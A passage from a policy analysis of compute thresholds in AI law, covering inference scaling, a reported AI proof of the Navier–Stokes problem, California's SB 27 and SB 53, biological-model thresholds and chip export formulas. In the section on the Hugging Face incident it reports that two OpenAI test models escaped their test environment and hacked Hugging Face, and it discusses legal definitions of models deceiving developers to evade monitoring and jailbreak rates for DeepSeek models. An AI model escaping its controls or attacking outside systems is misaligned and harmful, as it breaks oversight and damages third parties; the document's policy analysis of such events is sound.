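Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, put numbers on the trade-off. They start from the inference compute of a model with the usual balance between parameters and training data. In such a model, training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the compute for each token grows with the number itself. The cost of a token therefore rises with the square root of training compute. It is about 10^11 operations for a model trained with 10^24, and about 10^12 for one trained with 10^26. Spending more than this on an answer can make up for a smaller training run:

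| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Mathematics and coding | 100,000 to a million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

On most tasks, performance levels off after the first hundredfold saving. The figures come mainly from a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and David Atkinson at Epoch AI, supported by data from the programming system AlphaCode and a 2024 study of repeated sampling. On one benchmark, taking ten times as many samples helped as much as training with five times the compute. On another, a thousandfold increase in inference was worth more than a hundredfold increase in training. Pistillo and Villalobos warn that these experiments were not designed to measure the trade-off, which may differ between tasks.

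More recently, researchers have disagreed about how far the trade-off goes. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that inference scaling could "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* tested part of that argument on data and found diminishing returns, with performance levelling off after a certain number of tokens. Ord has also estimated that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. If so, a developer near a legal threshold would have a strong reason to prefer inference, because reinforcement learning counts toward the training total. But the estimate is too weak a basis for a legal rule. It rests mainly on charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model with the numbers removed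 from the horizontal axis, as gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) notes in summarising Epoch AI's objections.

Pistillo and Villalobos point out that saving training compute this way is often uneconomic, and their figures give a rough break-even point. Suppose a developer wants the ability of a 10^26 FLOP model but stops training at 10^24 and makes up the difference with 1,000 times the usual inference. Each token then takes about 10^14 operations, against 10^12 for the larger model, so a trillion tokens use up the roughly 10^26 operations saved in training. OpenAI was generating around 100 billion tokens a day when Epoch AI wrote *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*. At that rate, the smaller model would have used more compute in total after about ten days. A mass-market company therefore has little reason to avoid a threshold this way. Someone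 who needs only a billion tokens for one hard problem has more reason, because the extra inference uses about a thousandth of the compute that the larger training run would have.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators convert the excess inference into training compute and add it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 1,000 times the usual inference would count as a 10^26 model, well above the European threshold. They acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, where extra inference can reduce the training compute needed by up to 10,000 times. A model trained with 10^22 operations could then match one trained with 10^26, and hundreds of models exceed 10^23, with even more above 10^22. The recommendation also makes a model's legal status depend on how people use it. A developer could no longer work out that status before training,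 and the developer of an open model might never learn how heavily others run it.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-known example of heavy inference is a mathematical proof. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the proof shows that a smooth three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down. Whether this could happen had been an open question for roughly 90 years, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents took part, running on a model that the public cannot use.

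Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's figures in a post also titled *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first one started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) describes how groups of agents followed different lines of reasoning while OpenAI's researchers passed useful ideas between the groups.

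The size of the model is not public, so the computation can only be bracketed:

- For a model with 100 billion active parameters, each token takes 2 x 10^11 operations, and 130 billion tokens take 2.6 x 10^22. This leaves out everything the agents read.
- At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which Willison uses for a similar estimate, 130 billion tokens would cost $6.5 million. At Clark's price of $2 per chip-hour, that sum rents about 37,000 H100s for 88 hours, enough for about 9 x 10^24 operations.

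The higher figure is probably too high because public prices include a profit margin, though the internal model may cost more to run than Astra. Even that figure is below the European threshold, so if these estimates are right, solving the problem took less computation than training a model that the EU presumes to pose systemic risk. Training thresholds don't count any of the computation used to solve the problem.

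The case doesn't show that running many copies was enough by itself. OpenAI credited a "step change in performance" in its internal model, and it began the effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. Ten thousand copies of a weak model would probably have produced only bad proofs. The best defence of the premise that total training compute captures what matters is that training determines how much extra inference can achieve. But this supports the total only as a sign of potential, because the model's total was the same before and after the 88 hours.

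### A rate in place of a total

Kardashev measured a rate, and a rate seems better suited to computation that continues after training. Consider a cluster that performs 10^20 FLOP/s, the capacity at which the revoked US order required reports. If it runs a model that uses 2 x 10^11 operations per token, it can produce

10^20 / (2 x 10^11) = 5 x 10^8 tokens per second

The cluster could run ten million copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each, for a total of about 500 million tokens a second. The agents in the Navier–Stokes effort together wrote about 410,000 tokens a second, or 41 each, so in theory the cluster could support about 1,200 such efforts at once.

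Real clusters fall short of this. The blog post *token economics* (2026) explains that each step of writing takes as long as the slower of two tasks, doing the arithmetic and fetching data from memory. At every step, the chips must fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of each conversation. Serving many users together lets them share each fetch of the parameters, but each user's record adds to the data that must be fetched. The slowdown is greatest for agents, because they work with long records. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, which models the world's stock of two recent Nvidia chips serving one large open model, predicts shortages, particularly for such long-context work. If such losses took nine-tenths of the cluster's capacity, it would still run a million copies.

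Capacity and training totals are related, since a developer needs a large cluster to train a large model and can then use the same chips to run it. Epoch AI's analysis of compute allocation found that laboratories should use comparable amounts of compute for training and inference. The training total therefore gives some idea of how much inference to expect from a developer that runs its own models. It does not help estimate inference by a company that downloads an open model or a thief who copies a closed one, so a measure of capacity adds information in those cases.

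A threshold set as a fixed rate goes out of date just as a fixed total does. *Slowdown After 2028* puts 100,000 H100s, the size of the clusters that trained leading models in 2024, at about 10^20 FLOP/s. It puts a single site in Abilene, Texas, at about 1.1 x 10^21 FLOP/s in 2026, eleven times the old reporting threshold. By its figures, the capacity of leading training systems has grown about 3.6-fold a year.

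### Sharma's cognitive scale

Sharma's Cognitive Kardashev Scale already ranks civilisations by a rate of computation:

C = f x P x efficiency

C is in FLOP/s, P is the civilisation's total power in watts, f is the fraction of that power it gives to computing, and efficiency is in FLOP per joule. With Sharma's working efficiency of 10^12 FLOP per joule, the results are:

| Civilisation | Power (watts) | FLOP/s with all power | FLOP/s with 1% of power |
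|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity today | 2 x 10^13 | 2 x 10^25 | 2 x 10^23 |
| Type I | 10^16 | 10^28 | 10^26 |

To make these numbers easier to picture, Sharma divides them by 10^16 FLOP/s, a mid-range estimate of one human brain's computing speed. A Type I civilisation that used 1% of its power for computing would have the equivalent of ten billion brains, about one for each person. Published estimates for the brain differ by at least a factor of 100, and Sharma offers the unit only as a rough comparison.

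Data centres used about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, and Sharma assumes that AI accounted for 5% to 30% of their computing. That gives between 1.8 x 10^21 and 1.1 x 10^22 FLOP/s for AI, less than a thousandth of what humanity could reach by allocating all its power to computing. Sharma concludes that how much power people allocate to computing currently matters more than how much they have.

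Sharma also concedes that the scale does not measure who has access to the computation, which may be the most important question. The same 10^22 FLOP/s could belong to three companies or to everyone on Earth. Kardashev could ignore distribution because he treated a whole civilisation as one transmitter, but AI law has to consider it in order to place duties on particular companies.

### California's proposed cap on a share

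A bill before California's legislature would regulate something close to Sharma's f for each company. Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. According to *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026), the bill would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing resources and would limit how much they use to make AI systems that improve themselves.

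*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two main mechanisms, which would start on 1 April 2027. The first caps the percentage of a developer's compute that may go to research and development on frontier AI. The second is a waiting period after a model's parameters last changed, during which the developer may train, test and sell the model but may not use it to automate that research. The cap applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year. The bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait.

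Unlike a training threshold, the cap includes inference. Computation by agents that write code or plan experiments for the developer counts toward the cap, even though these agents don't change any model's parameters. However, the cap covers only AI research, so a project like the Navier–Stokes proof might fall outside it. The waiting period might not stop such a project either, because a developer can evaluate a new model during that period, and OpenAI described its September effort as an evaluation.

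Lifland and colleagues support the bill, and they advised one of its co-sponsors. They think it could slow AI development by a year or so if all goes very well. Their main worry is that it exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Because training methods keep improving, a company could do its research with new models below that threshold and avoid much of the bill's effect. The bill is meant to govern how computation is used, but this exemption would give it the same weakness as a training threshold.

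Another problem is that the bill measures the share by counting operations and lets each developer choose the method. Suppose a developer uses half its H100s for research in 16-bit arithmetic and half to serve customers in 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip runs twice as fast. At peak speed, research takes 50% of the chip-hours but only 33% of the operations. Lifland and colleagues note that developers with a wider mix of chips have more room for such choices. Independent checks of the reports would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap.

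A percentage cap also doesn't limit the total amount of compute. Under a cap of 40%, a developer with 10^21 FLOP/s could use 4 x 10^20 for research, and twice that after doubling its chips. The bill partly addresses this by allowing the Governor's Office of Emergency Services to impose other limits from July 2027. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but expects serious objections to its key provisions. He reports that one commentator who likes other parts of the bill is uneasy about percentage caps.

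### Megawatts, and what a rate leaves out

A threshold based on electrical power would be the closest legal equivalent of Kardashev's scale, but none of the frontier AI laws of the EU, California, New York or Illinois sets a threshold in megawatts. At the end of August 2026, California's legislature voted on several bills to regulate data centres (Trubey, 2026, *California lawmakers pass slew of data center bills on final night*), but regulating data centres is different from ranking AI systems by their power use.

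Such a threshold would be easy to enforce, because utilities already meter electricity. At Sharma's working efficiency, a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s draws 100 megawatts. But a megawatt threshold, like one in units of energy, would allow more computation with each generation of chips. It would also cover many buildings that have little to do with AI. If Sharma's range of 5% to 30% is right, most data-centre computing in 2024 served other purposes, such as streaming video and processing payments.

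Every measure of capacity is open to the objection that it shows what somebody could run, not what they are running. A cluster with room for ten million copies of a model might be idle, or it might be using all of them to help ten million students with their homework or to attack one bank's computer systems. Its FLOP/s rating is the same in all three cases, and its power use is the same in the last two. Kardashev could tolerate this uncertainty because he wanted to know what a civilisation was able to transmit, but a regulator has to distinguish homework help from an attack on a bank.

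Capacity thresholds can miss dangerous work as well as flag harmless work. Even on the higher estimate, the Navier–Stokes effort needed about 37,000 H100s, well below the roughly 100,000 needed to reach 10^20 FLOP/s. A customer could rent 37,000 H100s for four days from a company whose cluster was already on a regulator's list, and the rental would not change the list.

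## One number for many kinds of capability and risk

Training totals and capacity ratings count every operation equally, regardless of what the model learns or does with it. Legal tiers based on these counts rest on the assumptions that models with equal compute have similar abilities and that similar abilities are about equally dangerous. Kardashev needed neither assumption because all his transmitters did the same job, whereas AI models do very different jobs. The same model can also be far more dangerous with some users than with others.

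### Biology, images and language

Well-known models of different kinds differ in training compute by about five orders of magnitude.

| Model | Released | What it does | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 2021 | Predicts the shapes of proteins | 3 x 10^21 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 2024 | Makes images from text | 5 x 10^22 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 2025 | Makes video from text | 1.4 x 10^23 |
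| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | Writes text | 8.4 x 10^23 |
| ESM3 | 2024 | Designs proteins | 1.1 x 10^24 |
| Evo 2 40B | 2025 | Reads and writes DNA sequences | 2.2 x 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | Writes text | 3.8 x 10^25 |
| Grok-3 | 2025 | Writes text | 4.6 x 10^26 |

The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 and ESM3 published their totals, and the Grok-3 figure is Epoch AI's estimate. The figures for Evo 2 and the two Llama models come from the formula with the factor of 6. Those for AlphaFold 2 and Open-Sora 2.0 are hardware estimates that assume 40% utilisation. At $2 per chip-hour, Open-Sora 2.0's training cost of about $200,000 pays for 100,000 hours on chips with the H100's peak speed. This estimate leaves out the training of the image model its developers started from.

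A specialised model can excel at its task with very little compute. AlphaFold 2 earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and training it took less than a three-thousandth of the computation that triggers the EU's presumption of systemic risk. Training Stable Diffusion 3 took less than even the 10^23 operations that the European Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model, but a convincing fake photograph can do harm however little compute was used to train the model that made it.

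The training compute totals for ESM3 and Llama 2 70B differ by less than 30%, with ESM3's slightly higher. ESM3's developers used it to design a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Llama 2 can draft a letter or summarise a contract. Neither model can do the other's work, so ranking them by compute does not meaningfully compare their capabilities.

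The assumption that one number can represent many kinds of capability is more accurate for general-purpose language models. Ho and colleagues could combine 38 benchmarks into one index because models that do well on one tend to do well on others. A law that covers only such models can therefore rank them by capability without much distortion. But no such index can rank ESM3, a protein model, alongside them, so none can serve as a single scale for all of AI.

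### The separate line for biological data

Executive Order 14110 dealt with this problem by setting two training thresholds. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and on any model trained "primarily" on biological sequence data (the strings of letters that describe DNA, RNA and proteins) with more than 10^23. The order gave no reason for the lower threshold, but the table suggests that it was set because biology models are much smaller than the leading language models. A threshold of 10^26 would have missed all of them, and the order's drafters were worried about engineered pathogens.

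At least one model had already passed the biological threshold when President Biden signed the order. xTrimoPGLM, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap and Tsinghua University, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which comes to 6 x 10^23 operations. ESM3 and Evo 2 passed the threshold later. With only one threshold, the government would have had to either ignore these models or collect reports on hundreds of ordinary chatbots.

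The lower threshold still tracked danger only loosely, because the danger depended at least as much on the training data as on the amount of computation. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used fine-tuned Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 produced working viruses. The researchers used versions with about 7 billion parameters. Training the Evo 2 version took about 10^23 operations, almost exactly the order's threshold, and training the older Evo took fewer. The resulting viruses were harmless to people, and Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans and other animals from its training data.

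The word "primarily" left another gap. A developer could have trained a model with 10^25 operations, 45% of them on biological sequences and the rest on ordinary text, without having to report it. The biological portion alone would have taken 4.5 x 10^24 operations, 45 times the biological threshold. A general language model trained on few biological sequences can also help with biology, because its training data includes textbooks and laboratory manuals. The order's threshold for that kind of model was 10^26 operations.

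The state laws that kept the order's general threshold dropped its biological one. SB 53 applies only to foundation models, which it defines as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A protein model trained with 10^27 operations might fall outside the law because it is too specialised. The European Commission's rule of thumb has a similar effect because it depends on whether a model can produce language, images or video. The frontier laws of 2026 therefore have a single scale for general-purpose models and don't provide one for specialised biology models.

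### From capability to risk

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning after the main training run and extra computation at inference can all make a model more capable without a larger run, and different kinds of data need different amounts of compute. Hooker called the existing thresholds shortsighted and proposed that lawmakers specify which risks they are targeting, adjust thresholds as the field changes, and combine compute with other measures in an index of risk.

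One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model of 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters, but Llama 3 8B was trained on more text, so Falcon's training compute of 3.8 x 10^24 operations was only about five times as high. Falcon, the weaker model, would still have been in the stricter tier. Much of what Hooker described in 2024 has since happened on a larger scale, as Anthropic's low training totals and the Navier–Stokes proof show.

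Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related objection in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as those it covered, and criticised the bill for not considering whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He then commissioned the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. The report, by Bommasani and colleagues, named four areas where the public lacks information about AI models: how developers acquire data, their safety and security practices, testing before release, and the effects of models once people use them. A compute total gives no information about these. The report also mentioned the number of users as a possible basis for a threshold. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold.

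The risk from deliberate misuse depends on at least four things:

expected harm = attempts x chance of getting past the safeguards x chance that the model's help makes the difference x damage

Training compute is informative mainly about the third. The others depend on who has access to the model, how well it refuses harmful requests, and what tools it can use. For example, a model connected to a laboratory's ordering system can do things that it cannot do in a chat window.

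Models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, show how far safeguards can vary. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, pointed out that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's compute threshold, although the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models. With a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests in the Center's tests, compared with 8% for the American models. The base model behind R1 took about 3.3 x 10^24 operations to train, about a third of the European threshold.

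Suppose 1,000 people tried to misuse each kind of model, and these rates held. If the American model's help made the difference one time in 100, it would contribute to 0.8 successful attacks on average. If the weaker model's help made the difference only one time in 500, it would still contribute to 1.9, more than twice as many. These chances are invented, and a determined attacker would try more than one jailbreak, which would narrow the gap. If the weaker model's help were useless, easy access to it would not matter. Compute is therefore relevant to risk, but a tier based on compute alone can rank two models' risks in the wrong order even when it ranks their capabilities correctly.

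### The Hugging Face incident and California's law

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites Politico's finding that California's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the incident. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

There are two possible explanations. Either the models were not frontier models under SB 53, because they took less than 10^26 operations to train, or the event was not one that the law requires developers to report. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic blamed the compute threshold. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet the law's "reporting threshold", which could refer to either explanation.

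The statute's definition of a "critical safety incident" settles most of the question. It has four parts:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves the term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
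- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was reported hurt, and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion, so the first three provisions do not apply. The fourth comes closest, because a lawyer could argue that models that break out of a test environment have evaded their developer's controls. But it also requires that the models deceive the developer and materially increase catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could have replied that the models were being evaluated at the time. The state evidently did not think the incident qualified.

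The definition's four conditions were therefore enough to exclude the incident, however much compute was used to train the models. The compute threshold may have excluded the models as well, but the public does not know whether their training passed 10^26 operations. McCandlish's explanation is at best partial, because OpenAI would still have had no duty to report if California had lowered its threshold to 10^25 and changed nothing else.

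According to Constantin, OpenAI has asked the state to have SB 53 cover frontier models during training and evaluation. The company also wants developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information, whether or not anyone is killed or injured. The request, as reported, concerns the stage of development and the kind of event, and does not mention the number of operations.

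The vetoed SB 1047 is a good comparison because it used the same figure of 10^26. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. If the two models were above the threshold, that wording might well have covered them. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier one. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill's reporting system was meant to track "severe or high-risk events". The final definition covers severe events much better than merely high-risk ones.

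The result was different under European law. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, explains that the incident was reportable under the AI Act, and that OpenAI disclosed it to the EU's AI Office, but warns that future incidents may not be. The European rules have a lower compute threshold and a different definition of an incident, so the contrast alone does not show which difference mattered.

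### What California's November report recommends

On 18 November 2026, the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by its Government Operations Agency on how to strengthen the law. The Governor of California's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists recommendations that would widen the law's scope. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testing would cover training, development and deployment. Developers would have to report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for shutting their models down.

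The wider reporting rule is the most likely to close the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. Applying standards to "all AI companies" would also make the compute threshold less important, but the phrase could include a three-person firm that fine-tunes someone else's model. Even a modest testing requirement might be expensive for such a firm, and the summary gives no new compute threshold to separate it from OpenAI.

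Other recommendations would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, notes in *California's SB 53: The First Frontier AI Law, Explained* (2025) that SB 53 passed without SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut their models down fully, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. SB 53 mainly lets the state collect information. If the legislature adopts the new proposals, the state will also be able to stop a developer's work.

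### Matching the proxy to the duty

That change matters for Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's defence of compute thresholds in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept Hooker's point that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. If a law only requires developers to register models above a threshold, a crude proxy will at worst make some companies do unnecessary paperwork. A law that stops companies from deploying models needs careful cost-benefit analysis and criteria that can change over time.

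Casper and colleagues add that uncertainty about AI is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, similarly describes SB 53 as a law meant to generate evidence for later policy. On this view, demanding proof that 10^26 is the right number before requiring any reports would be self-defeating, because the reports would help show whether it is.

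A little arithmetic makes the argument more precise. Let p be the chance that a model above the threshold is dangerous, C the cost of imposing the duty on a harmless model, and B the net benefit of imposing it on a dangerous one. The duty is worthwhile on average if p x B is greater than (1 - p) x C, which means that

p > C / (B + C)

With invented but plausible figures, the required accuracy varies enormously:

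| Duty | Cost for a harmless model (C) | Benefit for a dangerous model (B) | Lowest p that justifies the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register or report | $50,000 | $100 million | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |
| Independent audit | $2 million | $200 million | 1%, or 1 in 100 |
| Six-month ban on release | $100 million | $1 billion | 9%, or 1 in 11 |

Epoch AI's median forecast puts 30 notable models above 10^26 operations at the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If one of the 30 were dangerous, p would be about 3%, enough to justify reports and audits but not a ban on all 30. If there were still only one dangerous model among the 235, p would be 0.4%, enough to justify only the reporting duty. The number of dangerous models may well rise as models become more capable, so the 2030 figure is not a prediction, but it shows how a threshold can remain good enough for a register after it has become too crude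 for heavier obligations.

This supports Casper and colleagues on registration, and also suggests that 10^26 is too high a threshold for it. When including a harmless model does little harm and missing a dangerous one does a lot, the law should include many harmless models. The biological threshold in Executive Order 14110 followed this logic. It triggered only reports, so it could be as low as 10^23 without imposing a great burden. A ban on release at the same level would have stopped the non-profit Arc Institute from publishing Evo 2 unless it first obtained an exemption.

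The Hugging Face incident shows a limit of the argument. Casper and colleagues discuss the drawbacks of covering too many companies, whereas California's reporting rule covered too few events. A narrow rule may still be better than no rule, but it can lead officials to believe wrongly that they would hear about a serious failure. Even the reports they receive may be of limited use because, as LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, the state laws do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence the developer must keep.

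The division between process and substance also does not separate light duties from heavy ones. OpenAI's proposal that developers monitor models during training counts as process regulation because it concerns how developers work. But *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and use a meaningful amount of compute. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, doubted that smaller competitors could absorb such costs. The expense of a duty is a better guide to how accurate the proxy must be than whether the duty regulates process or substance.

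Legislators can attach heavier duties to a compute threshold without any new evidence about the threshold itself. Critics of light rules often worry that heavier ones will follow. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to act, which is how democratic government should work. That is a good answer about the duties, but it doesn't address the reuse of the number. A federal order first used 10^26 to require reports. Illinois now uses the same figure, together with a revenue test, to decide who needs an independent audit every year. The proposed SB 27 would use 10^25 and a spending test to decide whose AI research the state may cap. Compute is still as rough a guide to danger as it was when the threshold only triggered reports.

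One way to avoid this is to address different risks with different policies, each with its own criteria for inclusion. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) endorse this view in the Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. A rule against discrimination in hiring, for instance, has to cover the systems that employers use, many of which are small. An emergency shutdown order has to apply to whichever model is causing the emergency. By then the state would have direct evidence of the danger, and a model trained with 10^24 operations could need shutting down as urgently as one trained with 10^27.

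## Measures that could replace or accompany training compute

Lawmakers who want a better measure than the number of training operations have a precedent in American export law, which once ranked computers by a single speed figure. Officials repeatedly raised the limits, then replaced the figure, and later wrote new formulas for AI chips.

### Speed limits for exported computers

In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell powerful computers to much of the world. The rules measured speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and set limits by destination. From 1996, companies could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual licence to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, India and Russia. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, exceeded one of the lower limits, and Apple used this in an advertisement.

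In October 2000 the government raised the limit for the same group of countries to 28,000 MTOPS, and to 45,000 for a more trusted group. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) gives the reason as "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". Three months later, the Bureau's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised the limit to 85,000, and by 2002 it was 190,000.

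Buyers could also get around the measure by linking many slower machines that needed no licence, and raising the limits could not fix this. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective, partly for this reason.

In April 2006 the government changed the formula after an agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate their export controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Export Controls*. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counted only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It weighted the speed of each vector processor, which applies one instruction to many numbers at once, by 0.9 and the speed of each other processor by 0.3. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*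 (2006) restated the control levels in the new unit, the weighted teraflop.

A better formula still needed regular revision. The main limit started at 0.75 weighted teraflops and had reached 12.5 by 2016. According to a rule reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the President reported to Congress in February 2011 on an increase that the Wassenaar governments had agreed fourteen months earlier, in December 2009. For the increase agreed in December 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary* dates the report to June 2016, about six months later. At the fourfold annual growth that Heim and Koessler give, training compute for the largest AI models would double in six months and grow fivefold in fourteen.

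The 64-bit formula suited weather forecasts and weapons simulations, but AI training uses much coarser arithmetic. Nvidia's A100 chip performs at most 19.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second, against 312 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic. When the United States decided in October 2022 to restrict the AI chips that China could buy, it therefore wrote another formula. A chip needed a licence if it met both of two conditions:

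- its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was at least 4,800, and
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

The A100 met both conditions, with a score of 312 x 16 = 4,992 and a connection of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same speed but a connection of 400 gigabytes a second. Its newer H800 was more than three times as fast as the first condition allowed, and was exempt only because its connection was slower. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 2,048 H800s.

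A year later the government dropped the condition on connections and added performance density, which is the speed score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to get the same computing power. A chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Controls also applied to a second band of chips, which started at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

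| Nvidia chip | Speed score | Connection (GB/s) | Density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 for the 2023 rule, just below both the 2,400 and 3.2 thresholds. The formula did not include memory speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100, which makes it good at inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence.

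Adding a second quantity to the chip export rules made them harder to avoid, but each time Nvidia improved whatever the formula left out. AI developers have had less reason to design around training compute thresholds, because crossing 10^26 operations mostly means writing reports, whereas the export rules decided whether Nvidia could sell a chip at all. Developers will have more incentive to stay just below the threshold if legislatures attach bans or expensive audits to it.

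AI laws probably should not copy the chip formula's weighting by precision. The formula counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, whereas the laws count both equally. The weighting makes sense for hardware, since a chip can usually do twice as many operations at half the precision. But DeepSeek found that training mostly in 8-bit arithmetic raised the loss by less than 0.25%. If an 8-bit operation contributes almost as much to training as a 16-bit one, counting it as half would let developers train considerably more capable models below the threshold.

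### Four criteria

California now has to consider the same kind of revision. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists factors for the state's yearly review, and three of them can serve as criteria for any measure: whether a developer can apply it before training, how simple it is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The section also directs the Department of Technology to align with any federal definition that fits the law's purpose, so Congress may end up setting California's threshold. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

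A fourth criterion is how closely the measure follows capability. The 64-bit formula of 2006 was simple, and anyone with a chip's specifications could check it, but it stopped identifying the most important computers once those computers were running neural networks.

Training compute does well on the first three criteria and badly on the fourth. Effective compute follows capability more closely, but outsiders cannot readily verify it. Limits on computing rate or electrical power apply to what someone could run, regardless of what they actually run. The more promising alternatives use other kinds of evidence.

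### The European list and the revenue test

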